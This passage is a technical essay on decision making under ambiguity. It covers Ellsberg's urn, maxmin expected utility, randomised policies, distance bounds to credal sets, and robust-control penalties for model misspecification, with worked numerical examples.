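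Maximin over the credal set produces both choices, since 1/3 exceeds 0 and 2/3 exceeds 1/3. As Ellsberg pointed out, looking only at the worst payoff would not produce them, because all four bets can pay nothing. The set can also be narrower than in the table. If λ lies between 0.25 and 0.45, a bet on black has a worst-case value of 0.25 and a bet on red or yellow 0.55, and both rankings stay the same. The rankings require only that the set have members on both sides of λ = 1/3.

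Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put such questions to colleagues and let them reconsider their answers in light of Savage's axioms. Several kept their choices, including, Ellsberg wrote, Savage "when last tested by me". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many subjects in later experiments choose the same way, though some experiments suggest the pattern is less common than people usually think. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices differently. People who offer bets in ordinary life often have an advantage, and subjects who suspect the same of the experimenter could make Ellsberg's choices while holding precise probabilities.

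Even if the choices reflect ambiguity, they are consistent with rules other than maximin. Ellsberg thought that many people treat the worst outcomes as somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without expecting the worst. That is a milder rule than taking the minimum over every composition the urn's description allows.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986; journal version 1989) gives a theorem that identifies which patterns of preference are equivalent to maximin, and so shows what maximin commits an agent to.

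As in Savage's framework, an act gives a result for each state of the world, but here the result is a lottery with known odds. If the state is the colour of the ball, one act might give a 50% chance of the prize if the ball is black and nothing otherwise. This lets the agent compare known and unknown chances, and lets acts be mixed state by state. An even mixture of a bet on black and a bet on yellow gives a 50% chance of the prize if the ball is black or yellow, and nothing if it is red.

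Several of the axioms are standard. The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive, as Savage also required, and it is continuous. If one act's result is at least as good as another's in every state, the agent ranks the first act at least as high as the second. The agent also strictly prefers at least one act to another.

A Bayesian also accepts the independence axiom, under which an agent that prefers f to g also prefers a mixture of f with any third act h to a mixture of g with h in the same proportion. Together with the standard axioms, this implies that the agent evaluates acts with a single probability distribution.

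The urn shows why a cautious agent would object. The agent considers black and yellow equally good bets, each with a worst-case value of 0. It should then remain indifferent when each bet is mixed evenly with a bet on yellow. But mixing yellow with yellow is still just a bet on yellow, with a worst-case value of 0, while mixing black with yellow gives a 1/3 chance of winning under every member of the set. The second mixture is a hedge, since each bet does well where the other does badly.

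Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the independence axiom only for acts h that are constant, meaning that they give the same lottery in every state. They call this certainty-independence. A constant act can't hedge anything. If it has utility c, mixing it with f in the proportions 1 − α and α changes the worst-case value to

min over P of [ α · E_P(f) + (1 − α) · c ] = α · min over P of E_P(f) + (1 − α) · c,

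where P ranges over the credal set and E_P(f) is the expected utility of f under P. Mixing two acts with the same constant therefore cannot reverse their order.

The other distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion. If the agent is indifferent between f and g, it considers hedging with any mixture of them at least as good as choosing either one.

The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the agent prefers the act with the higher minimum expected utility over C. The preferences determine C uniquely and u up to the choice of zero and unit.

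The core of the proof is geometric. The agent is indifferent between each act and some constant act, whose utility we can use as the act's value. We can write an act as a list of utilities, one for each state. Certainty-independence implies that adding a constant to every entry adds the same constant to the value, and that doubling every entry doubles the value. Together with uncertainty aversion, it also implies that the value is a concave function of the list. A plane that touches the graph of a concave function from above lies on or above it everywhere. Because better results never lower the value and constants add to it, the plane's slopes are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution. C is the set of these distributions, and an act's value is the height of the lowest plane at that act, which is the act's minimum expected utility over C.

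The lotteries make the proof easier, but the rule doesn't depend on them. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren later gave axioms for the same rule using Savage's kind of acts.

### Are the two axioms reasonable?

Certainty-independence does not allow an agent to become more cautious about unknown odds as the stakes rise. Suppose someone considers a bet on an unknown urn as good as a known 45% chance of winning when the prize is a dollar, but only as good as a known 30% chance when the prize is a house. How much they value houses and dollars can't explain this, because the prize is the same on both sides of each comparison. Maximin rules out this pattern because the worst-case probability of winning is the same whatever the prize. Hill relates the axiom to one of Savage's, which requires that a person's preference for betting on one event over another not depend on the stakes.

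Gilboa and Schmeidler defend their axiom by saying that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than other mixtures, so they are less likely to reverse their preferences. This is a reason to expect people to satisfy the axiom, but it doesn't show that someone who is more careful when a house is at stake than when a dollar is at stake is making a mistake.

Uncertainty aversion doesn't describe well how people bet at long odds. Suppose one urn holds balls of ten colours in equal numbers and another holds the same colours in unknown proportions. Hill reports that people tend to prefer betting on a colour from the unknown urn. A maximin agent that considers all ten colours equally good bets can't share this preference. Its worst-case probabilities for the colours in the unknown urn are equal and can't sum to more than 1, so each is at most 10%, the chance of drawing that colour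 from the known urn.

Someone who cites Ellsberg's choices in favour of maximin can dismiss the preference for the unknown urn as wishful thinking only if they have an independent reason to trust people's judgement with three colours but not with ten.

### A set inferred from choices

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest two interpretations of C. It can describe the agent, as a Bayesian's prior does, but with many distributions instead of one. Or it can be the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, in which case they take the theorem to support Wald's minimax rule. The theorem proves only that an agent satisfying the axioms acts as if it used some set. The second interpretation also assumes that this set matches what the agent knows about the problem.

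Hill illustrates the gap with an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. Our information allows any probability of black from 0 to 1. With this set, maximin ranks a bet on black from this urn below a bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones, which seems far too cautious. Someone who instead chooses as if the probability were between 0.4 and 0.6 may have further beliefs about how people fill urns, or may not mind unknown odds very much, and we can't tell which from their choices.

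Ann is more uncertainty averse than Bob if Bob accepts an uncertain act in place of a sure amount whenever Ann does. Hill cites a theorem that, if the two have the same utility function, this holds exactly when Ann's credal set contains Bob's. A wide set can therefore reflect a person's attitude to uncertainty as well as limited evidence. This is a problem when one group provides the beliefs and another the values. Climate scientists who report a set of distributions to a government, for example, may find it hard to keep their own attitude to uncertainty out of the report.

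### Tossing a coin

Ellsberg never let his subjects choose both an urn and a colour freely. He noted that they could otherwise toss a coin to pick a colour, which might have changed their choices. In the three-colour urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each guarantee nothing. But suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and bets on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Its chance of winning is then

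½ · λ + ½ · (2/3 − λ) = 1/3

for every λ. With a coin, a maximin agent that can choose between black and yellow does as well as it would by betting on red.

The coin also closes a gap between two ways of ordering the choices. Suppose the agent commits to a policy first and nature then picks the worst member of the set. Without a coin, betting on black or yellow guarantees 0. Now suppose nature has to commit first, and the agent knows its choice before betting. The agent bets on the more likely of the two colours, so nature does best by making them equally likely, and the agent wins with probability 1/3. The minimax theorem says that once the agent can randomise, the order makes no difference:

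max over σ of [ min over P in C of V(σ, P) ] = min over P in C of [ max over σ of V(σ, P) ].

Here σ is a randomised policy, given by the probability that the agent follows each ordinary policy. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the theorem for finite games, which include the case of finitely many policies and a credal set with finitely many corners.

The set must be convex for this to work. Suppose it contains only two distributions, one with all 60 balls black and one with all 60 yellow, and none of their mixtures. Flipping the coin still guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning. But an agent who knows which distribution holds wins with probability 2/3, so the two sides of the equation differ. Adding the mixtures lowers the right side to 1/3 and leaves the left side unchanged.

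The distribution P* that gives the minimum on the right is called the least favourable prior. It is the prior under which the highest achievable expected utility is lowest. The maximin policy σ* is always a Bayes policy against P*, meaning that no policy has a higher expected utility under P*. To see why, let v be the common value of the two sides. The policy σ* has an expected utility of at least v under every member of the set, including P*. No policy has more than v under P*, so σ* has exactly v there and is a Bayes policy.

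In the urn, the least favourable prior gives each colour a probability of 1/3. Betting on black outright is also a Bayes policy against this prior, yet its worst-case value is 0. An agent that maximises against the least favourable prior therefore still has to pick the maximin policy from among those that tie.

The least favourable prior depends on the utilities. If winning on black is worth 2 and winning on yellow is still worth 1, the maximin agent now bets on black with probability 1/3 and on yellow with probability 2/3, which guarantees an expected utility of 4/9. The least favourable prior gives black a probability of 2/9 and yellow 4/9, so that both bets are worth 4/9. Its probability for black has fallen from 1/3 to 2/9 although we have learned nothing about the urn, so it would be odd to call such a prior the agent's opinion about the urn.

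Randomising helps only when different policies have different worst cases in the credal set. In the example of the bold and cautious policies, model 2 is the worst case for both, so any chance of choosing the bold policy lowers the guarantee below 3.

### When nature can see the coin

The guarantee of 1/3 holds only if the urn's contents don't depend on the coin. If somebody fills the urn after seeing the coin land, they can leave out whichever colour the agent is about to bet on, and the agent wins nothing. In general, if the state can depend on the outcome of the randomisation, a randomised policy is worth only the average of the worst-case values of the policies it mixes. That average can't exceed the highest of those values, so randomising never helps. The state-by-state mixtures in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms rely on a similar assumption, since a lottery's odds don't depend on which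 state is true.

The same point applies to Ingrid's bet. If she tosses a coin for her answer after hearing the question, she is right half the time whichever question Omega picks. The bet is then worth the 0.05 that Bob expected, so she should accept it. If Omega can also predict the coin, the worst-case value drops back to −0.475 and she should refuse. Infra-Bayesian work allows for such cases by keeping policies deterministic and treating a random number generator as part of the environment, which may bias the generator.

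The assumption is safe for an urn that somebody filled and sealed yesterday, but less safe against an opponent who can read the agent's code.

### What still separates the two methods

Where the minimax theorem applies, a single choice can't show whether an agent is a Bayesian or is maximising the worst case, because a Bayesian with the least favourable prior could also choose a maximin policy. Wald's result on admissible policies already suggested this, and the minimax theorem identifies the prior.

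The difference appears across several choices. A Bayesian who strictly prefers a bet on red to a bet on black must have λ below 1/3, and one who strictly prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow must have λ above 1/3. The maximin agent has both preferences, without learning anything between the two choices. A Bayesian with λ equal to 1/3 is indifferent in both cases and might make the same choices. But if the prize for black rises by a tenth in utility, this Bayesian switches from red to black, while the maximin agent stays with red.

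The two methods also disagree about whether the coin is worth tossing. To the Bayesian with λ equal to 1/3, betting on black and tossing the coin are both worth 1/3. For the bet on black, 1/3 is an average over the possible contents of the urn, and if all 60 balls are yellow, the actual chance of winning is 0. Tossing the coin wins with probability 1/3 for each of the 61 possible numbers of black balls. That guarantee still assumes that the description of the urn is correct. If somebody has replaced ten of the 60 balls with white ones, the coin wins with probability 5/18, or about 0.28, however the other fifty divide between black and yellow.

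## Measuring how far reality lies from the nearest member of the set

Replacing ten of the balls with white ones puts the true distribution outside the credal set, because every member gives white balls zero probability. But the coin-tosser's chance of winning falls only from 1/3 to 5/18. The drop is limited because, in general, an agent's value can fall below its worst-case guarantee by at most the distance from the true distribution to the nearest member of the set. The derivations and numbers below are original calculations from the definitions, except for results credited to named works.

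### Two bounds and their proof

Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the distribution over histories that a policy produces in the true environment, and Q the one it produces under some model. The model overstates the policy's value by

E_Q(U) − E_P(U) = Σ (Q(h) − P(h)) · U(h).

Only histories that are more probable under Q than under P add to this sum. Call the set of these histories A. Since no utility exceeds 1, the sum is at most Q(A) − P(A). No other event has a larger difference in probability, so Q(A) − P(A) is the total variation distance d(P, Q). Therefore

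E_P(U) ≥ E_Q(U) − d(P, Q).

Now take a credal set C, and let W be the policy's worst-case value over it. Every member Q has E_Q(U) ≥ W, so E_P(U) ≥ W − d(P, Q) holds for every member. The member nearest to P gives the strongest version:

E_P(U) ≥ W − d(P, C),

where d(P, C) is the distance to the set. If a policy's utilities span a range other than 1, the distance is multiplied by the length of that range.

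In the altered urn, white has a true probability of 10/90 and every member of the set gives it 0, so the distance to the set is 1/9. The bound therefore guarantees the coin-tosser a chance of winning of at least 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. The actual chance is slightly higher, at 5/18, because the coin-tosser would have won on only half of the replaced balls.

Adding members to a set can reduce its distance from reality, because that distance is measured to the nearest member. It can also lower the worst-case value, which is the lowest value under any member. The guarantee improves only if the distance falls by more than the worst-case value does.

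### Why a ball around a model gains nothing

Suppose a bet pays 1 if won and 0 if lost, the agent's model gives a 0.8 probability of winning, and the true distribution is 0.15 away from the model. The first bound guarantees a value of at least 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. A cautious agent might replace the model with a total variation ball, the set of all distributions within some radius of the model. Under the worst distribution in the ball, the probability of winning is lower by the full radius, and so is the bet's value.

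| Radius | Worst-case value | Distance from the truth to the ball | Certified value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

Until the ball includes the truth, each increase in its radius lowers the worst-case value by as much as it reduces the distance between the ball and the truth. After that, a larger radius only lowers the guarantee.

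Some policies lose less than the full radius. If a policy yields exactly 0.8 in every history that the model allows, moving a probability of 0.15 to a history worth 0 lowers its expected value by 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, so the ball of radius 0.15 gives a guarantee of 0.68. This is higher than the 0.65 from the first bound because the calculation is more exact, but both use only the model and the distance of 0.15.

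### Where the gain comes from

A credal set helps when its shape reflects what the agent knows. Suppose that in a series of twenty coin tosses, each odd-numbered toss lands heads with probability 0.6 whatever came before it, and the agent knows nothing about the ten even-numbered tosses. In reality, the even-numbered tosses follow one fixed pattern.

An agent that wants a single model might treat the even tosses as fair coins. This model gives the actual pattern a probability of 1/1024, while its true probability is 1. The two distributions match on the odd tosses, so the distance between them is 1023/1024. The model values a bet that pays 1 if the third toss lands heads at 0.6. The first bound guarantees only 0.6 − 1023/1024, which is uninformative because the bet can't be worth less than zero. Using a ball large enough to contain the truth would be no better, since it would need a radius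 of 1023/1024 and the bet's worst-case value would be 0.

The agent could instead use the set of all distributions in which each odd toss has a 0.6 chance of heads, given everything before it. The set is convex, because averaging distributions that all give 0.6 still gives 0.6. It contains the true distribution, so the distance is 0, and the bet is worth 0.6 under every member. The second bound therefore certifies 0.6, whatever the pattern of the even tosses.

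Whatever an agent knows about the true distribution leaves some set K of distributions possible. The lowest expected value over K is the highest value the agent can guarantee from that knowledge, because any higher guarantee would be wrong if the true distribution were the worst member of K. A ball is the right set when the agent knows only a model and a limit on its error. In the odd-and-even example, another set is better because the agent also knows which part of the model is accurate.

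### What a distance confined to the payoff would show

The comparison above understates how good the fair-coin model is for this bet, since the model gives the exact chance of winning. The first bound fails because total variation distance also counts errors about tosses that don't affect the payoff. If we measure the distance only between the two distributions of the payoff, it is 0, and we can also certify 0.6 with the single model. For this bet, the credal set has no advantage over the single model with a well-chosen distance.

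The credal set is useful when the agent has to choose between bets. Suppose one bet pays 0.7 if the third toss lands heads, and another pays 1 if the fourth toss does. The fair-coin model values them at 0.42 and 0.5, so an agent who trusts it takes the second bet and gets nothing if the fourth toss lands tails. With the credal set, the worst-case values are 0.42 and 0, so the agent takes the first. The credal set records that the 0.42 rests on knowledge and the 0.5 on a guess, a difference missing from the fair-coin model. However, the cautious agent misses the payoff of 1 if the fourth toss lands heads.

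A distance can be defined for any class of payoffs, from a single payoff to all of them, as the largest gap between the expected values that two distributions give to any payoff in the class. Statisticians call this an integral probability metric. If the class consists of all payoffs between 0 and 1, the metric equals the total variation distance. A narrower class gives a smaller distance and a better guarantee, but only for policies whose payoffs belong to the class.

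*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) extends this family to imprecise probabilities by comparing capacities, which assign each event a number but need not add up as probabilities do. For example, a credal set defines a capacity that assigns each event the lowest probability given by any member of the set. The paper also gives conditions under which the extended distances are true metrics.

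### Errors over many steps

Small errors about single observations can add up to a large distance between whole histories. Suppose that after any history, the model and the truth differ by at most ε in total variation about the next observation. We can then simulate the two side by side, using shared random numbers, so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. Over T steps they agree throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)^T, which gives

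d(P, Q) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ T · ε.

With ε = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.10 after ten steps and 0.63 after a hundred. Over a hundred steps, a policy worth 0.8 under the model is therefore guaranteed only 0.17. The distance reaches these bounds if, for example, a machine breaks down with probability 0.01 at each step and the model gives breakdowns zero probability.

Errors of other kinds build up more slowly. Suppose the odd tosses really land heads 57% of the time and the model says 60%. After ten such tosses, the formula above gives an upper bound of 0.26 on the distance, but the actual distance is about 0.08. KL divergence gives a tighter bound because it adds up over independent tosses, at about 0.0019 per toss. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, or 0.10 after ten tosses. This bound grows with the square root of the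 number of tosses.

A credal set that describes each step separately can avoid the build-up. For example, the set might require only that each odd toss land heads with probability between 0.55 and 0.65, given all earlier tosses. The true probability of 57% satisfies this, so the distance to the set is 0 at any sequence length. A policy whose reward is the share of odd tosses that land heads is therefore guaranteed an expected reward of at least 0.55, whether there are ten tosses or ten million. A ball around the 60% model in the space of distributions over whole sequences would need a radius close to 1 to contain the truth over ten million tosses, so it would guarantee almost nothing.

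If the true distribution lies outside the permitted set, the formula for T steps applies again, with ε now the distance at each step from the true distribution to the nearest permitted one. This requires that the set allow any permitted next-step distribution to follow any history.

### The distance depends on the policy

P and Q are distributions over the histories that a policy leads to, so the same model can be exact under one policy and badly wrong under another. In the example below, two models differ in the cure rates they assign to two drugs.

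| Policy | True cure rate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average with weight 0.8 on model 1 | Worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always drug A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| Always drug B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 |

A hospital that has only ever used drug A would find that model 1 fits its records perfectly. The distance is 0 under that policy, but 0.5 under the policy of using drug B. Anyone who assumed the distance was also 0 for drug B would certify an 80% cure rate for a drug that cures 30% of patients. An agent that searches for the policy with the highest value under its model is more likely to make this mistake, since a policy can score highest because the model overestimates its value.

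Neither model is right about both drugs, but for each drug one of them is exactly right, so the distance from the truth to the set is 0 under either policy. The second bound requires only that some member of the set be close to the truth for the policy being evaluated, and this can be a different member for each policy. Maximin picks drug A here, while an average with weight 0.8 on model 1 picks drug B.

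The example favors maximin because each model overestimates the cure rate of the drug it gets wrong. Suppose the cure rate of drug A under model 2 were 0.2 instead of 0.9. The worst-case values would then be 0.2 for drug A and 0.3 for drug B, so maximin would pick drug B. Patients would get the guaranteed cure rate of 0.3 instead of the 0.6 that drug A offers, even though the distance to the set would still be 0.

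A single model gives a stronger result about choices than a credal set does. Let π be the best policy under the model and π* the best policy in reality, and let d and d* be the distances between model and truth under π and π*. The true value of π is at least its value under the model minus d. Its value under the model is at least that of π*, which is at least the true value of π* minus d*. The agent's regret relative to π* is therefore at most d + d*. For a credal set, the same steps show only that the agent does nearly as well as the best available guarantee, and the best policy in reality may do much better.

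### Realizability when the data come from one member

If the distance to a set is 0, the set contains the truth, as realizability requires of a list of models. Statistical learning theory uses the same word for a condition on predictors, which output an answer for each input. There, realizability holds if some predictor in the class never makes a mistake. With finitely many predictors and n training examples, the predictor that fits the examples best then has an error rate of at most

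(ln(number of predictors) + ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 predictors, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is just under 1%. The proof is short. A predictor with an error rate above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−εn). Adding up this probability over all the predictors limits the chance that any bad one survives. The result assumes that the examples and the later test cases come from the same distribution.

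Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, drops that assumption and supposes only that both distributions belong to the same credal set. This gives two versions of the classical condition. "Credal realisability" requires a predictor that never errs under at least one member of the set. "Uniform credal realisability" requires such a predictor for every member, though the predictor may differ between members.

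The proof fails under the weaker condition because the training data may come from a member under which every predictor makes mistakes. The best fit then need not be perfect, so the argument about survivors no longer applies. The uniform condition again guarantees a perfect fit. Cuzzolin only sketches the generalised theorem and does not specify how the bound depends on the class, the set and δ.

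The first bound of this section can give a crude version under the uniform condition. The classical theorem limits the best-fitting predictor's error rate under the distribution that produced the training data. Moving to another member of the set can raise the error rate by at most the distance between the two. The worst error rate over the set is therefore at most the classical bound plus the largest distance between any two members. For a wide set, this sum may exceed 1 and be uninformative, since a predictor trained under one member may fail completely under another.

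In *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), by Caprio, Cuzzolin and two others, the learner instead receives several training sets, each drawn from its own distribution, and the credal set describes the remaining uncertainty.

### Replacing a credal set with a simpler one

An agent may also have to approximate its own credal set, for instance if it can store only finitely many distributions. Troffaes (2007) works out the resulting error in *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice*. Two sets are δ-close if, for every distribution in either set, the other contains a distribution such that the absolute differences between their probabilities sum to at most δ over the outcomes. Half of this sum is the total variation distance. Unlike the distance from reality to a set, δ-closeness applies in both directions, so the approximation must have a member near every member of the original and no members far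 from all of them.

Troffaes also allows for rounded payoffs. If each payoff is off by at most a share ε of the payoff range, with ε below 1/2, a member's expected value differs from its counterpart's by at most ε + δ(1 + 2ε) of that range. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.16. The argument behind the first bound would also work with δ/2 in place of δ, so this bound is larger than necessary.

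The paper then shows how these errors affect which options are chosen. It uses E-admissibility, which keeps every option that is best under at least one member of the set. An option is near-optimal if, under some member, it falls short of the best by no more than a small margin. For small errors, every option that is optimal in the original problem is near-optimal in the approximate one, with a margin of about 2(ε + δ) times the largest payoff range. Every option within that margin in the approximate problem is within about 4(ε + δ) times that range in the original. An agent that keeps all the near-optimal options therefore keeps every option that is optimal in the original problem, and none that falls far short of the best under every member.

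A similar result holds for maximin with exact payoffs. If every member of the original set lies within total variation distance t of some member of the approximate set, and vice versa, then no policy's worst-case value differs by more than t between the two sets. The policy with the highest worst-case value under the approximate set then has a worst-case value within 2t of the best under the original set, because the agent may overrate the policy it picks by up to t and underrate the one it should have picked by up to t.

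Storing a close approximation can take a lot of memory. For distributions over 16 outcomes with δ = 0.1, Troffaes gives an upper limit of roughly 10²¹ members. Halving δ raises the limit to roughly 10²⁶, and doubling the number of outcomes instead raises it to 10⁴⁴. An agent that only compares options in pairs or uses maximin can work with just the extreme points, which may be far fewer. But E-admissibility can give different answers when the set is replaced by its convex hull.

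### A price for leaving one model

Instead of fixing a set in advance, an agent can let the distance enter the evaluation itself. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule of this kind from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate errors in their models. The agent has one reference model q and values a policy at

min over p of [ E_p(U) + λ · KL(p‖q) ],

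where p ranges over all distributions and λ is a positive number. We can picture an opponent who chooses p to hurt the agent but has to pay λ for each unit of KL divergence from q. A high λ keeps the opponent close to the model, and a low one expresses great fear that the model is wrong.

The minimum has a simple formula. Let Z = E_q(e^(−U/λ)), and let p* be the distribution that gives each history h the probability q(h) · e^(−U(h)/λ)/Z. Writing out the definition of KL divergence shows that

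E_p(U) + λ · KL(p‖q) = λ · KL(p‖p*) − λ · ln Z.

The last term does not depend on p, and the divergence from p to p* reaches its minimum of 0 when p = p*. The opponent therefore chooses p*, and the policy's value is −λ ln Z. Compared with the reference model, p* makes histories with low utility more likely.

For the bet that pays 1 with probability 0.8 under the model, the formula gives these values:

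| λ | Chance of winning under p* | Penalised value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit (∞) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.16 |

The penalised value also gives a guarantee. Because it is a minimum over all distributions, the true distribution P satisfies E_P(U) ≥ (penalised value) − λ · KL(P‖q). If the true chance of winning is 0.65, the divergence is 0.061, and with λ = 1 the guaranteed expected utility is 0.705 − 0.061 = 0.644. With λ near 1.3 the guarantee is exactly 0.65, the same as from total variation. The agent can calculate the penalised value without knowing the divergence, but needs an upper bound on the divergence to get a guarantee from it.

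Ranking policies by −λ ln Z is the same as ranking them by the expected value of −e^(−U/λ) under q, so a Bayesian who fully trusted q but disliked risk more would make the same choices. A sceptic could therefore explain the agent's choices without mentioning a wrong model. Bets with known odds, such as the spin of a roulette wheel, would distinguish the two explanations, because a general dislike of risk applies to those bets and the penalty does not.

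### Several models, each of them an approximation

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) extends the penalty to a set of models. It calls the models in the set "structured", meaning that each has some scientific or other substantive motivation. All other distributions are "unstructured" and serve only to describe ways in which the structured models could be wrong. The paper quotes the statistician George Box's advice that it is "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". The minimisation follows this advice in one respect, because the opponent introduces only errors that change the policy's value.

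If S is the set of structured models, the criterion values a policy at

min over p of [ E_p(U) + min over q in S of c(p, q) ],

where c(p, q) is a measure of how far p lies from q. The inner minimum is the distance to the nearest structured model. It is 0 for members of a closed, convex S and positive for everything else, so the agent takes distributions outside the set into account but discounts them more the further away they are. The paper describes them as a "protective belt" around the structured models.

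With c(p, q) = λ · KL(p‖q), the agent can reverse the order of the two minimisations, and the criterion becomes

min over q in S of [ −λ · ln E_q(e^(−U/λ)) ].

The agent calculates Hansen and Sargent's penalised value for each structured model and takes the lowest. It never has to list the unstructured distributions. Several familiar rules appear as special cases:

| Structured models | Finite λ | λ → ∞ |
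| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Hansen and Sargent's penalised value | Ordinary expected utility |
| Several | The penalised criterion for a set | Maximin over the structured models |

As λ approaches 0, the value falls to the lowest utility the policy can yield in any history with positive probability under some structured model.

The criterion can lead to a different choice from maximin. Suppose an agent can take 0.55 for certain or a bet that pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The bet wins with probability 0.6 under one structured model and 0.8 under the other. Under maximin, the bet is worth 0.6 and the agent takes it. With λ = 5, the bet's penalised value is 0.58 and the agent still takes it, but with λ = 1 the value is 0.48 and the agent prefers the certain 0.55, even though the bet has the higher expected utility under both structured models.

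Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues use this kind of case to define neutrality towards misspecification. An agent is neutral if it always prefers one option to another when the first has the higher expected utility under every structured model. They prove that, among agents who use their criterion, the neutral ones are exactly those who use maximin. On this view, a maximin agent guards against not knowing which model is right, but not against all of them being wrong. Agents who fear misspecification still follow the models in simpler cases. With a KL penalty, if one event is at least as likely as another under every structured model, the agent will bet on the first rather than the second at the same stakes.

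Whether maximin can be described as neutral depends on which models go into the set. An agent who widens the set until it probably contains the truth is also guarding against misspecification, even though the rule is still plain maximin. The paper separates the two precautions by including only models that have their own motivation in the set and using the penalty to account for everything else.

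### Where the penalty comes from in the axioms

The theorem behind the criterion starts from two rankings of the options. One is a dominance relation, which contains the comparisons the agent can defend to other people and may leave some pairs unranked. The other governs the agent's choices and must be complete because the agent has to choose something. Consistency requires the second ranking to follow the first wherever the first compares two options. Caution requires the agent to choose a guaranteed outcome over an uncertain option unless the dominance relation ranks the uncertain option at least as high.

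These axioms, together with conditions that tie both rankings to the structured models, lead to the criterion. The dominance relation ranks one option at least as high as another if its penalised value is at least as high under every structured model. The agent's actual choices rank options by the lowest of those values. Much of the pessimism comes from the caution axiom, which says that an agent should prefer certainty whenever it lacks a defensible comparison, and the theorem gives someone who doubts that axiom little reason to accept it.

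This approach avoids a problem with Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, in which the credal set is inferred from the agent's choices and so mixes the agent's information with their attitude to uncertainty. Here the structured models are given as part of the problem. If two agents have the same models and utilities but make different choices, their penalties must differ. The agent with the lower penalties is more averse to uncertainty, and Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues attribute the difference to fear of misspecification.

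The KL version raises the same difficulty for several models as for one. Taking the lowest value of −λ ln E_q(e^(−U/λ)) gives the same ranking as plain maximin over the structured models with −e^(−U/λ) in place of U. Fear of misspecification therefore works like extra curvature in the utility function. The paper's other main example makes this easier to see. With a quadratic measure of distance in place of KL divergence, the value of a policy becomes the lowest, over the structured models, of

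E_q(U) − Var_q(U)/(2λ),

as long as the policy's utilities are not too spread out for the formula to be valid. Here Var_q(U) is the variance of the policy's utility under q. An agent with this penalty marks down options with variable results, even if the variation has nothing to do with the part of the model that is wrong.

### A credal set with soft edges

A penalty function can describe information, as a credal set does. Plain maximin corresponds to a penalty of 0 inside the set and infinity outside. If the penalty outside is finite instead, distributions just outside the set count a little less than its members.

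The difference matters when two sources of information conflict. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and another says 0.8. If each statement is treated as a credal set with one member, the two sets have no distribution in common, so maximin has nothing to minimise over. If the agent instead adds the KL divergences from the two statements, the total is smallest when the chance of heads is 0.71. That minimum is 0.05, which measures how far the experts disagree. The sum gives both experts equal weight. If the agent trusted one more than the other, it would have to choose a different multiplier for each.

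### Surprises that every model rules out

The choice of distance also determines which errors the agent guards against. KL divergence is infinite when a model assigns zero probability to something that can happen, so a KL penalty gives no protection against an event that all the structured models exclude. Under the axioms of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, if two options are certain to have the same result under every structured model, the agent must treat them as equally good, even if their results differ in an event those models exclude.

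Suppose the lowest possible utility is 0, and the opponent is penalized λ per unit of total variation distance instead of KL divergence. The opponent then moves probability from a history to the worst one whenever the history's utility exceeds λ, so the policy's value is the lowest expected value of min(U, λ) over the structured models. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, any λ of at least 1 leaves them unchanged, and the criterion is plain maximin. This is equivalent to the second bound, which states that moving one unit of total variation distance away from the set lowers the agent's expected utility by at most one unit.

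Suppose every structured model assigns probability 0 to a vault flooding, and that storing documents there is worth 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it floods. The KL criterion gives this policy a value of 1 for every λ, and so does maximin. If the true chance of a flood is 0.01, the guarantee based on KL divergence is vacuous, but the second bound still guarantees a value of at least 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

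## Choosing the set: its shape and its width

A credal set has to stay close to the truth without including bad cases that could never occur. The usual methods for building one differ mainly in the information they start from.

### Limits on probabilities and averages

The most direct way to choose the set is to turn what the agent knows into constraints. The set contains every distribution P with a ≤ E_P(f) ≤ b, for one or more quantities f. If f is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits the event's probability, as "at most 25 red balls" did for the urn.

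Suppose a shop knows only that daily demand for a product averages 100 units and is never negative. The chance that demand reaches 200 could then be as high as 1/2, because demand might be 0 on half of all days and 200 on the others. If the shop also knows that the standard deviation is 20, the highest possible chance drops to about 0.04. Sets of this kind tend to fail because their worst member is a distribution that no real shop would meet, like the 0-or-200 one. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes one remedy, which is to admit only distributions with a plausible shape, such as those that are symmetric or have a single peak.

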